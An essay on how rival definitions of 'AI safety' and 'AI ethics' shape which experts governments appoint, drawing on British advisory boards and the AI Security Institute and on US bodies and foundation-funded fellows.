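Some people concerned with present harms also distrust the word "safety". Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this turned a demand to end racial violence into a programme for modernising the police, and helped lead to mass imprisonment. Chen fears that activists who accept "safe AI" will be left checking audits and risk assessments, unable to object to the surveillance that makes AI profitable. The analogy does not prove that this will happen, but there is a real danger that officials will write remits too narrowly. A panel on safe workplace monitoring, for example,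 might spend all its time on error rates and never ask whether employers should be monitoring people at all.

### Ruling the other side out

Researchers can also try to keep rivals off a panel by arguing that those rivals have no expertise to offer. Critics of AI safety make two arguments of this kind, that catastrophic risk is speculative and that it is ideological.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2022 paper by Raji and colleagues for the argument that fears of losing control of AI assume it works, when many systems in use do not. This is a good objection to treating a faulty welfare algorithm as an early superintelligence. But the most capable models have improved greatly since 2022, so the argument is now a weaker reason to dismiss research on them.

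Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and the philosopher Émile Torres made the second charge in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks influential in Silicon Valley. These include transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to transcend human limits; effective altruism; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these outlooks drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual task. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the motivation for building AGI to twentieth-century eugenics. It also accuses the movement of using the language of safety to evade accountability. A minister who accepted this argument would be unlikely to appoint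 someone from that movement to a safety panel.

The historical argument is limited because where a belief came from does not show that it is false. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, also notes that Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone pursuing AGI holds these views. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, finds the label useful for showing outsiders what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. For example, Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cost lives, but both assume that AI will transform the future. However, Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists fear advanced AI without being transhumanists. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which examines the assumptions behind talk of AGI, similarly warns that sceptics, including Gebru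 and Torres, risk making their targets look more uniform than they are.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. In their abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific use but cannot properly test an undefined one such as AGI. Safety engineers have long thought this way. Fearnley and Habli (2025) explain in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that a system's safety depends on where people use it and what it is for.

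Testers can still check a general model for a particular danger, such as whether it helps a novice make a pathogen, without listing all its possible uses. Such a test can reveal a danger but cannot show that the model is safe overall. The engineering argument is therefore strong against a company that says it is building "safe AGI". It does not justify excluding safety researchers, since Yudkowsky also thinks nobody currently knows how to build AGI safely, and both he and Torres support a moratorium on AI research. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also rejects AGI as a goal, on the grounds that researchers should set specific aims and involve more disciplines and communities.

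Critics of AI ethics say it is political. When a committee that advises the White House discussed the scope of AI safety in March 2024, one attendee told Albergotti of a worry that a broad definition would mix political subjects such as content moderation with non-political ones such as bioweapons. Conservatives might then dismiss all of it as "woke AI". This is a serious practical concern, because an agency that needs support from both parties could lose its bioweapons work over a row about the ethnicity of people in AI-generated pictures. That might justify separate agencies, but it does not show that researchers on bias lack expertise.

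Bioweapons policy is also political, because someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable and which researchers or companies will bear the burden of restrictions. Fearnley and Habli note that safety engineers make such value judgements whenever they call a risk acceptable. Nelson added that several of the wider concerns, such as fraud against the elderly and the mental health of young people, had some support in both parties.

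A related complaint is that ethics is too vague for engineers to use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that scholars still dispute whether anyone can measure fairness in AI. Yet ethics researchers have developed bias audits and standard documents that describe a dataset or a model's limits. Safety researchers have trouble with measurement too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to code the themes of the 163 papers outside the disengaged majority. About three-quarters of the papers from each field discussed what evaluations can establish. One ethics paper argued that many benchmarks never define what they measure. A safety paper found that tools for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true might only be detecting whether it contains a "not". Nobody independently checked the coding of themes, but these examples show that safety research can be vague too.

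### Who is to blame for industry's influence

Companies employ many AI researchers and fund much of their work, so these researchers cannot easily protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders, as the National Academy's panel did. Instead, each side tends to describe the other as compromised by industry.

At an event hosted by the news site Truthdig, transcribed as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled that effective altruists were once on the fringe of AI and she could avoid them. She said they had since put hundreds of millions of dollars into the AI company Anthropic and come to dominate funding, so that she felt they were "preventing me from doing my job". On this account, ethics researchers are defending an independent field against rich intruders. The argument has some force, because the public has reason for doubt when the same donors fund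 both the development of powerful AI and the work of defining its risks. Chen adds that critics accuse people who predict doom of distracting the public from their own business interest in selling AI.

Writers more sympathetic to AI safety blame the companies and how they use the word "safety". The indefinite pause Yudkowsky proposes would ruin the leading developers, so it is odd to accuse him of promoting them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn of "safety-washing", in which a developer declares its concern about future catastrophe while resisting effective regulation. Fearnley and Habli cite another version from Ren and colleagues, in which developers present general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

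Ethics researchers inside companies also depend on their employers. Albergotti reports that Google moved 90 per cent of one AI ethics group into its trust-and-safety team. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, one of whom has a post at Google DeepMind, say that funding and lobbying may be the main drivers of confrontation between the fields, but they did not study this. *Measuring the Machine* accepts that money contributes to the divide but calls it simplistic to blame money alone. An official choosing a panel could ask every candidate to declare their funding, whatever their field.

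### How much "AI safety" should cover

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition of AI safety that would include research from both fields. Under their "Safety Conception", research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI. They compare this with two narrower definitions. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field entirely or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems, and the Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

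They judge each definition by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether adopting it would reduce harm. On the first test, they observe that most technical safety research consists of experiments on current models. Methods for making a model robust or understanding how it works apply to small harms as well as large ones, so defining the field by future catastrophe would arbitrarily exclude much of this work. The engineering definition would exclude other research that safety specialists consider central, such as philosophical arguments about whether an intelligent machine would seek power.

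The second test compares three imagined research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. In the first, people choose projects and experts solely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The other two start by ruling some projects and experts out, so they will probably prevent less harm. The catastrophic definition also encourages gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on a current model, and only one adds that the result will hold for future, more powerful systems. Under this definition, only that team's work counts as safety research, and the people most likely to add such a claim are those who already accept the definition.

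Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that research on catastrophe would lose out. They say it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it were the best way to prevent harm. They suspect it is not the best way, but do not argue for this at any length.

Their second test is less informative than it looks, because they stipulate that members of the broad community choose by merit, and people who choose by merit from a longer list can hardly do worse. Real committees are short of time and may be unable to compare harms as different as a misdiagnosis and human extinction. Albergotti asks readers to imagine that the US workplace safety regulator also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, raised the same objection from within ethics, complaining that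 the 2023 summit's declaration had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun".

But Albergotti objects to giving one organisation too many jobs, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a research field. A broad field can include organisations with narrow tasks, just as medicine covers every disease and a hospital can still have a heart unit. A narrow task also need not imply anything about other people's expertise. For example, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* covers only technical ways of preventing large-scale harm, and adds that technical means alone cannot deal with problems such as mass surveillance.

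Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety still excludes AI ethics work on who may legitimately hold power, on transparency as a value in itself and on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, because none of it is mainly about preventing harm. A government that adopted their definition would need to seek expertise on those subjects separately.

### An older meaning of "safety"

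Fearnley and Habli ask how the meaning of safety has changed, without judging which definition is best. They use the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep, the gradual widening of the meanings of words connected with harm. A word can come to cover new kinds of things, as when "bullying" spread from playgrounds to offices and the internet. It can also come to cover milder cases, as when "bullying" came to include unintentional or one-off acts.

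One argument starts from safety engineering, the discipline behind the international standards for safety-related electronics and for cars. Safety engineers usually consider a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. By that definition, the argument goes, systemic injustice and existential risk are both new kinds of concern. Harm to emotional wellbeing is a milder version of an old concern, since engineers traditionally looked for physical injury and severe psychological damage.

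Neither side has a strong claim to the original meaning of "safety". Nelson says the broad definition came first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini dislike the catastrophic definition but say it is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Both accounts may be right about different communities. But safety engineers were using the word long before any of them, and were not mainly thinking of discrimination or machines taking over.

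Fearnley and Habli's classification is less convincing for extinction, because death is a traditional harm. They answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the ability to create a worthwhile future. Even so, a system that killed a billion people would fail any engineer's test of safety. The new task is to judge a kind of accident that has never happened. Injustice can also cause ordinary injuries, for example by delaying medical treatment.

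Fearnley and Habli find advantages and drawbacks in widening the concept of safety. Developers often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A wider concept pushes them to specify which harms they considered and for whom. But if everything becomes a safety issue, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

### One faulty model under four definitions

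Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, and the model underestimates how ill patients from a minority group are. The definition of "safety" affects whether this counts as a safety problem and whom a government would ask about it.

| Definition of AI safety | Does the faulty model count? | Likely experts |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional safety engineering, as in Fearnley and Habli | Yes, because delays injure and kill patients | Emergency doctors, safety engineers, statisticians |
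| Preventing any harm from AI, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer | Yes, for the injuries and the discrimination | The same people, plus researchers on fairness, health inequality and how staff use the model |
| Preventing future catastrophe | Only if the fault helps explain more dangerous systems | Researchers on misalignment and dangerous capabilities |
| Engineering methods only | Yes, as a reliability problem | Machine-learning and safety engineers, but no sociologists |

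Which experts the hospital needs could also depend on what caused the fault. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and associates it with settings where nobody is attacking the system. If an outsider had corrupted the model's training data, the hospital would need security specialists.

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of experts might matter. Suppose 1,000 patients need urgent care, 800 from the majority and 200 from the minority. The model misses 24 of the majority patients (3 per cent) and 16 of the minority patients (8 per cent). An engineer who allows 5 per cent overall would pass it, because it misses 40 patients in all, or 4 per cent. If the hospital adjusts the model so that it misses 4 per cent of each group, it misses 32 majority patients and 8 minority patients, which is still 40. Someone counting only injuries would see no improvement,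 while a fairness researcher would say the hospital had corrected a serious wrong. The adjusted model also misses eight more majority patients, who might disagree with the fairness researcher. A careful safety engineer would check each group's results too, so a panel of engineers would not necessarily overlook the bias. But a panel with nobody who studies fairness is more likely to report only the total.

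### What they would still disagree about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to distinguish disputes about facts from conflicts over values. One way to start is to remove every remark about the other side's motives, history and funding. The remaining disagreements are about probability, evidence and moral priority.

Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, since people who expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will naturally worry about it more. Gebru, however, recalls being told more than ten years ago that even a tiny chance of extinction by AI should take priority because so many people might live in the future. Brennan replies that those who work on the problem do not rely on tiny chances and generally expect powerful AI before 2100.

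The two arguments differ in how much they depend on concern for future generations. With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people now living, so people can care about it for ordinary reasons, provided they can do something useful about it. A one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight expected deaths, and the case for caring then depends almost entirely on how much weight people give to those who do not yet exist.

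Disagreements over evidence are harder to settle with a calculation. Much safety research assumes that lessons from current models will carry over to more powerful ones, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini say is more plausible in some cases than in others. People who act only on harm that has already occurred cannot prepare for an unprecedented disaster, but those who rely on forecasts may keep preparing for one that never comes.

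People who agreed on the probabilities and the evidence would still disagree because of their values, as the hospital example shows. Differences in values also lead researchers to disagree about how to train AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 37.5 per cent of the papers they classed as confrontational dealt with teaching models what people want, compared with about 10 per cent of the papers that did not engage with the other field. Some of the confrontational papers question whether developers can combine conflicting values into a single target.

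If a company releases a powerful open model, anyone can download it, including criminals, and the company cannot take it back. If it keeps the model private, a few companies control who can use the technology and on what terms. Researchers who agree on the size of both dangers could still disagree about how much central control is justified.

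## How a remit selects experts in Britain

On 7 September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new research team inside the British government, named a board of experts to advise it on risks from the most capable AI models. Two days later the government closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which helped companies and public bodies use data and algorithms responsibly. The two boards had very different members. Both belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so differences between countries or ministries cannot explain the contrast.

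Only some of the evidence supports the conclusion that AI safety displaced AI ethics. The ethics board had been losing support for two years, and one of its eight members had co-founded Anthropic, which calls itself an AI safety company.

### Two remits and two sets of people

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation started work in 2018 as a purely advisory body, according to SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched* (2018), with a founding board that ranged from the philosopher Luciano Floridi to the Bishop of Oxford. Ministers replaced most of that board in September 2021. Under its new terms of reference, the centre was to "unlock the value of data" responsibly through joint projects with organisations in every sector (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021). Public services were an important part of its work, and one of its main products was the Algorithmic Transparency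 Recording Standard, which public bodies use to explain the algorithms that help them make decisions about people. The government paid the board's members to give technical and cross-disciplinary advice and to help set priorities, but they did not control the centre's budget or sign off its publications.

In April 2023 the government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for their own products. Ministers said it would help Britain adopt safe AI. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its first progress report described its mission as building a team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The report's examples were that models capable at programming might increase the threat of cyberattacks and that models capable in biology might increase the threat of biological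 attacks.

| Board | Member | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics centre | Neil Lawrence (interim chair) | Professor of machine learning at Cambridge, formerly at Amazon |
| Ethics centre | Rumman Chowdhury | Led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team |
| Ethics centre | Jack Clark | Co-founder of Anthropic, formerly OpenAI's policy director |
| Ethics centre | Eddie Copeland | Runs a technology office for London's boroughs |
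| Ethics centre | Martin Hosken | Cloud technologist at the software company VMware |
| Ethics centre | Marion Oswald | Legal academic who chaired a police data ethics committee |
| Ethics centre | James Plunkett | Executive director at the charity Citizens Advice |
| Ethics centre | Mimi Zou | Legal academic and co-founder of a legal technology company |
| Taskforce | Yoshua Bengio | Pioneer of deep learning and Turing Award winner |
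| Taskforce | Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI |
| Taskforce | Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser |
| Taskforce | Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Taskforce | Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security |
| Taskforce | Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor and leader of the medical royal colleges |
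| Taskforce | Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Technology investor and the prime minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit |

The two boards' membership lists have no name in common. Three of the seven people on the Taskforce's board were national security officials, and the ethics board had none. The ethics board had two legal academics, someone who worked with local councils and someone from a charity that advises people about benefits and debt, while the Taskforce's board had nobody with a similar background.

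The Taskforce explained its choice of these people more plainly than governments usually do. It wanted a board that joined AI researchers to the security services because some risks from frontier systems "touch areas of national security". The choice makes sense given the remit. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires people who understand models and people with clearance to discuss pathogens, whereas deciding whether a council should disclose how it detects benefit fraud requires knowledge of councils, administrative law and the people whom the system flags. Donelan (2023), then secretary of state, argued similarly in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that only governments could run tests related to national security, because the tests need very sensitive knowledge.

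The remit did not determine every seat on the board, however. The Taskforce said it chose Stokes-Lampard because it also wanted someone who could speak about uses of frontier AI "on the frontlines of society". A head teacher or a benefits adviser would have fitted that description equally well. The Taskforce also drew on other expertise below board level. Its partners included the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit whose founders were to help develop "social evaluations" of models, and Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in checking the software of safety-critical systems. The Taskforce therefore consulted a wider range of people than sat on its board, but these partners worked on particular projects and did not guide the Taskforce as a whole.

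### Access and money

Under the ethics board's terms of reference, a minister was to attend at least once a year. When the board first met, in October 2021, the minister Julia Lopez made opening remarks and then left, according to the minutes of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

The Taskforce had much better access to ministers. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported jointly to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the secretary of state. Its director, Ollie Ilott, had just come from running Sunak's domestic private office, and Clifford was helping to prepare Sunak's summit. The security officials on the board already had senior government jobs. Some of this access came with the subject, since intelligence chiefs see ministers whatever they are advising on. The rest reflected Sunak's personal interest.

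The DMA, a marketing trade body, reported that the government announced £9 million to create the ethics centre, compared with £100 million for the Taskforce. Both were launch sums, not yearly budgets, and neither board controlled the money. Testing frontier models also requires expensive computing and researchers whom AI companies pay very well, so the funding gap is a poor measure of how much ministers cared about each subject.

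The ethics centre at first had more staff than the Taskforce. It had the equivalent of 29.9 full-time staff at the end of the 2022–23 financial year, according to Murray (2025), *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. According to the Taskforce's report, the whole department had one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June 2023. By the autumn the Taskforce had 14, as well as its civil servants, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament.

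### The ethics board's last meeting

The ethics board met for the last time on 5 September 2023, two days before the Taskforce announced its own board. Seven members attended and Clark sent his apologies. The minutes of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023) show that AI safety already took up much of the centre's time. Its staff were drafting the government's response to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, running a new £1 million annual AI prize and helping to prepare the summit.

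The board pointed out that "AI safety" was ambiguous and needed a clear definition. The staff replied that for the Taskforce and the summit, "safety" meant "long-term frontier risks". In effect, officials already had a working definition, and it left out most of what the board's members knew about. The board also worried that the "surge" of work on the summit and the Taskforce would leave too few people for algorithmic transparency.

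John Whittingdale, the minister who had announced the board's appointment two years earlier, joined for the final item. Members told him that the summit's framing could divide people who work on AI. They suggested that the government define "safety", asked it to involve local councils, and wondered how the centre's work would continue amid competing priorities. Whittingdale thanked them for their feedback, which is the only reply recorded in the minutes.

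The exchange is good evidence of how a framing affects which advice counts. Officials chose the summit's subject before inviting the board's comments, and the members who commented were about to lose their seats. The exchange is much weaker evidence of why the board closed, because that decision had already been made. One member later said the board heard around August that it would be closed.

### Why the board closed

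Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the Bishop of Oxford, who had sat on the founding board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, that the members' terms had simply ended (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023). The dates support him. The government announced the board on 10 September 2021, its members had two-year terms, and it closed on 9 September 2023. The headline of The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* is therefore misleading. But the terms of reference allowed a one-year extension and, normally, a second term. They did not require the board to close, so the end of the terms explains the timing of the closure better than the reason for it.

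The department gave The Record another reason: it wanted to draw on a broader group of experts without a formal board. It treated the AI Council, which had advised on the national AI strategy, the same way. Scully (2023), in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, told Parliament that the council's terms had ended too, and the department invited its members to join a wider pool of advisers. In March 2023, before it announced the Taskforce, the government had committed to reviewing the council's role. Since the council was not an ethics body, its closure suggests that the department had tired of standing boards in general. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the department was celebrating a new standing board for the Taskforce that same week.

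Officials decide which experts in a pool to consult and about what, whereas a board meets regularly, publishes its minutes and can raise subjects nobody asked it about, as the ethics board did when it criticised the summit. The board's members had come through the standard public appointments process, and one told The Record that their varied backgrounds helped make the centre independent.

Former insiders thought politicians had lost interest in the centre. An ex-official told The Record that its purpose became much less clear to government over the course of four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, and that "they weren't invested in what we were doing." The ex-official and the board member cited by The Record were both anonymous, and people whose organisation has lost influence may look for someone to blame. Lawrence, who spoke on the record, had "strong suspicions" about the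 closure but said nobody had discussed it with him beforehand.

Public records confirm that the decline started too early for the Taskforce to have caused it. In UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), Whittingdale dropped the idea of giving the centre a basis in law and having it report separately to Parliament. He told it to concentrate on putting the government's data and AI policy into practice. This was more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought frontier models to most politicians' attention. Ministers were then looking for a permanent chair, but Lawrence was still interim chair when the board closed. Twelve members had attended the first meeting, but the list that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation updated in April 2022 had eight names.

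Ministers may have subordinated ethics first to innovation and later to safety. In evidence to a Lords committee, published by UK Parliament, Camrose admitted that the government's emphasis had moved towards safety after its AI White Paper of March 2023. He described this as a correction to the paper's tone, which had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety", but insisted that its content had not. This explanation was convenient for a minister, but it fits what Whittingdale had done in 2021. On this account, the summit and the Taskforce drew attention and staff away from an ethics board that was already weak.

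Clark's membership also complicates the idea of a contest between two camps, because an ethics remit did not keep safety people out. One member out of eight did not, however, make the board expert in catastrophic risk. Clark owned part of Anthropic and declared his shares in the register of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. He might have been harder to appoint to the Taskforce's board, because the Taskforce said that a "neutral third party" had to test companies' models, and Anthropic was one of three that had agreed to give it access. A remit can rule people out because of their interests as well as their expertise. Hogarth had a similar problem, and told a Lords committee that he was selling valuable investments because of his role.

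Lawrence could plausibly have sat on either board. He had worked on machine learning for more than 20 years, and he gave evidence to the Lords beside Hogarth. But he thought talk of artificial general intelligence was "a misleading framing", because it did not help anyone decide what to regulate now. The Taskforce's remit would have allowed it to appoint a machine-learning professor with that opinion, but the people who chose its board did not use this freedom to include disagreement about frontier risk.

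The centre continued its work after losing its board. The government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit without changing its remit, and Murray put its staff at the equivalent of about 32.9 full-time posts at the end of the 2023–24 financial year, slightly more than before. Headcount does not measure what staff worked on, and the board's last minutes suggest that some of them spent their time on the summit. In January 2025, DSIT split the unit's role among several of its teams.

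### From safety to security

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Donelan said its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its founding remit was wider than the Taskforce's board would suggest, covering both safety and security. Donelan's examples of what the institute might produce included techniques for finding bias in training data and ways for the public to help assess risks.

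These were only possibilities, and the institute mostly hired people to test models. After a year it had more than 30 technical researchers. At that point the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, described its advisory board as consisting of "National Security, technical and other specialists", and still listed Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins among them.

In February 2025 a new government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) confirmed in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Yet he also said, in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver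 Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change".

Both statements can be true if the institute had done little on bias to begin with. Hogarth, by then its chair, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". That fairly describes the Taskforce's first report, though the report also constantly uses the term "AI safety". Hogarth had two accurate descriptions of the same organisation and chose the one that suited the new government, much as Tyndall chose between accurate descriptions of science.

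Critics thought the change was real. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted experts who feared a move away from safety and towards national security. Their worry about bias was justified, because the institute might eventually have studied it, but the minister had now publicly ruled that out. An official who wanted to add a discrimination lawyer to the institute's advisory board would now have to justify the appointment.

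The renamed institute still differed from an ordinary security agency. Kyle's letter still included the risk that models might cause harm without people directing them, and cited the International AI Safety Report on it. This risk, loss of control, is the central worry of the AI safety community. So although Kyle presented the boundary as one between security and everything else, he drew it between AI safety in the narrow sense and AI ethics.

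Kyle said that other parts of DSIT would deal with bias, and mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance (ways of checking that systems are trustworthy). Both had been projects of the ethics centre, whose successor his department had broken up the month before. DSIT was still nominally responsible for the work, but the work no longer had its own unit or a board to check its progress.

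### The institute in 2026

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026), bringing it closer to the prime minister. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce to lead the government's whole AI strategy. Ilott, the institute's founding director, runs the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

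The AI Security Institute's leaders have mostly come from the group that started it or from the intelligence world, even though its name, its department and the governing party have all changed since 2023. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete had become director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer. De Zoete, who had led the setting up of the institute as Sunak's adviser on AI, replaced an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ. Burnikell had been head of safety at the original Taskforce. In September Jade Leung moved from chief technology officer to vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

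The AI Security Institute's stated mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and it also develops and tests ways of reducing those risks. In February 2026 it announced grants for 60 alignment projects and said new partners had brought the programme's total funding to £27 million. One would have expected the institute to drop this research if "security" had meant only terrorism and crime.

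The institute's advice now reaches the prime minister. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (*The Straits Times*, 2026) reports on a letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Burnham, dated 29 November 2026. It quotes the institute as warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that people must always keep control of AI, and called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. Downing Street published his remarks and the letter about ten minutes apart. Officials had presumably planned them together, so the letter is evidence that the institute has access to Burnham, but not that its advice changed his mind.

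### When the older remit came back

A later panel provides a check on the 2023 comparison. In July 2025 the government published terms of reference for a Responsible AI Advisory Panel, whose remit is how the government itself builds and uses AI. If remits influence who gets appointed, this panel's members should resemble those of the old ethics board more than those of the Taskforce's board, even though a different party was in power.

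The panel's members, who include Neil Lawrence, come from organisations including a trade union body, the association of local councils, a bank, the parenting website Mumsnet and two universities. None of the biographies published by the Government Digital Service, which runs the panel, mentions alignment or catastrophic risk. One member, who now runs Girlguiding, used to work at the National Cyber Security Centre.

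The panel has less formal standing than the ethics board had. Its members serve unpaid for one year and give an hour or two a month, under the terms in Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025). But it was set up to report directly to a minister, and a minister attended its first meeting in March 2026. Its chair, Jeni Tennison, wrote in Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that it cannot certify that public bodies are using AI responsibly, or represent all the communities affected. In July 2026, a reorganisation moved the Government Digital Service to the culture department and responsibility for AI in the public sector to the Cabinet Office, which may have weakened the panel further. Unless the panel moved too, it now sits in a different department from the policy it advises on.

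This is limited support for the idea that a remit influences which kinds of expert a government appoints, because the terms of reference also included an explicit request for a balance of members from business, universities and civil society. Ministers who want a broad panel can write a broad remit and also specify the seats, so a broad remit can accompany a broad panel without causing it.

At the Taskforce, at least one important selection came before the narrower remit and may have helped to shape it. Sunak's government appointed Hogarth as chair in June 2023, after he had argued in the *Financial Times* magazine for slowing "the race to God-like AI". The word "frontier" and the security-minded board came in September. Even then, the formal remit was broader than the board. Later that month, Camrose (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the core mission still included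 helping the public and private sectors to use AI models safely. People like Copeland and Plunkett knew a lot about that part of the mission, but the Taskforce chose its board almost entirely for the frontier work.

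## How appointments become disputes over expertise in the United States

In the United States, much of the argument over AI advice has been about who pays particular people, where they used to work and whether their work counts as science. The official mandates were often broad enough to include researchers from both AI safety and AI ethics.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 created the National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president. Under the Act, the commerce secretary must appoint members from universities, companies, federal laboratories and civil society, including civil rights and disability rights organisations. The committee's subjects range from economic competitiveness to ethics and safety, so a fairness researcher needs no special argument to qualify.

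The US AI Safety Institute had a narrower job and few senior posts. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement and technical standards. The institute was to carry out the department's duties under Biden's executive order on AI, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In February 2024, the commerce secretary named Elizabeth Kelly director and Elham Tabassi chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

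NIST also gathered several hundred organisations into a consortium to support the institute. It said the members included academic teams studying how AI will change society and representatives of professions that already use it. The Department of Homeland Security's AI board, also created in 2024, had only about two dozen seats, which the secretary filled with company chief executives, civil rights leaders and academics, among others. An organisation can join a large consortium without displacing anyone, but it shares with hundreds of others whatever influence membership brings. Officials filling a small board or a leadership team have to choose between candidates, which gives the people they pass over a reason to object.

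### Fellows paid by a foundation

In October 2023, before the institute existed, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article reported that Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

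Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that staff funded by Open Philanthropy worked in all three Senate offices that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had chosen to look into AI. The Horizon Institute, which placed fellows in government, had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

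Critics made the larger claim that the fellows were persuading policymakers to put catastrophic risks ahead of other concerns, and that this benefited AI companies with ties to the network. More than half a dozen sceptical AI and biosecurity researchers told Politico that the network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the first report for *Fortune*, described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

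A funder who pays someone's salary in a Senate office gains access, but that isn't evidence that the office acted differently. A bill or hearing that changed after a fellow worked on it would be better evidence. At least one case also fits poorly with the claim about company interests. The Washington Examiner reported that effective altruists tended to support export controls on advanced chips, partly to keep enough of them for American firms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disputed that American firms were short of chips.

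The critics' best argument is that funding is imbalanced. One person told Politico that the money for AI fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided". If only one research community can afford to lend staff to Congress, legislators will mostly hear from that community, even if every fellow is honest. This supports funding fellows from other fields too, but it gives no reason to think that any individual fellow is incompetent.

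### The RAND grants

Two months later the same foundation came up in a dispute over research money. On 14 December 2023 six leaders of the House science committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the new institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from the Office of Valerie Foushee, lists the signers. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reports their concern that the institute might fund outside organisations with no guarantee that the research would be transparent.

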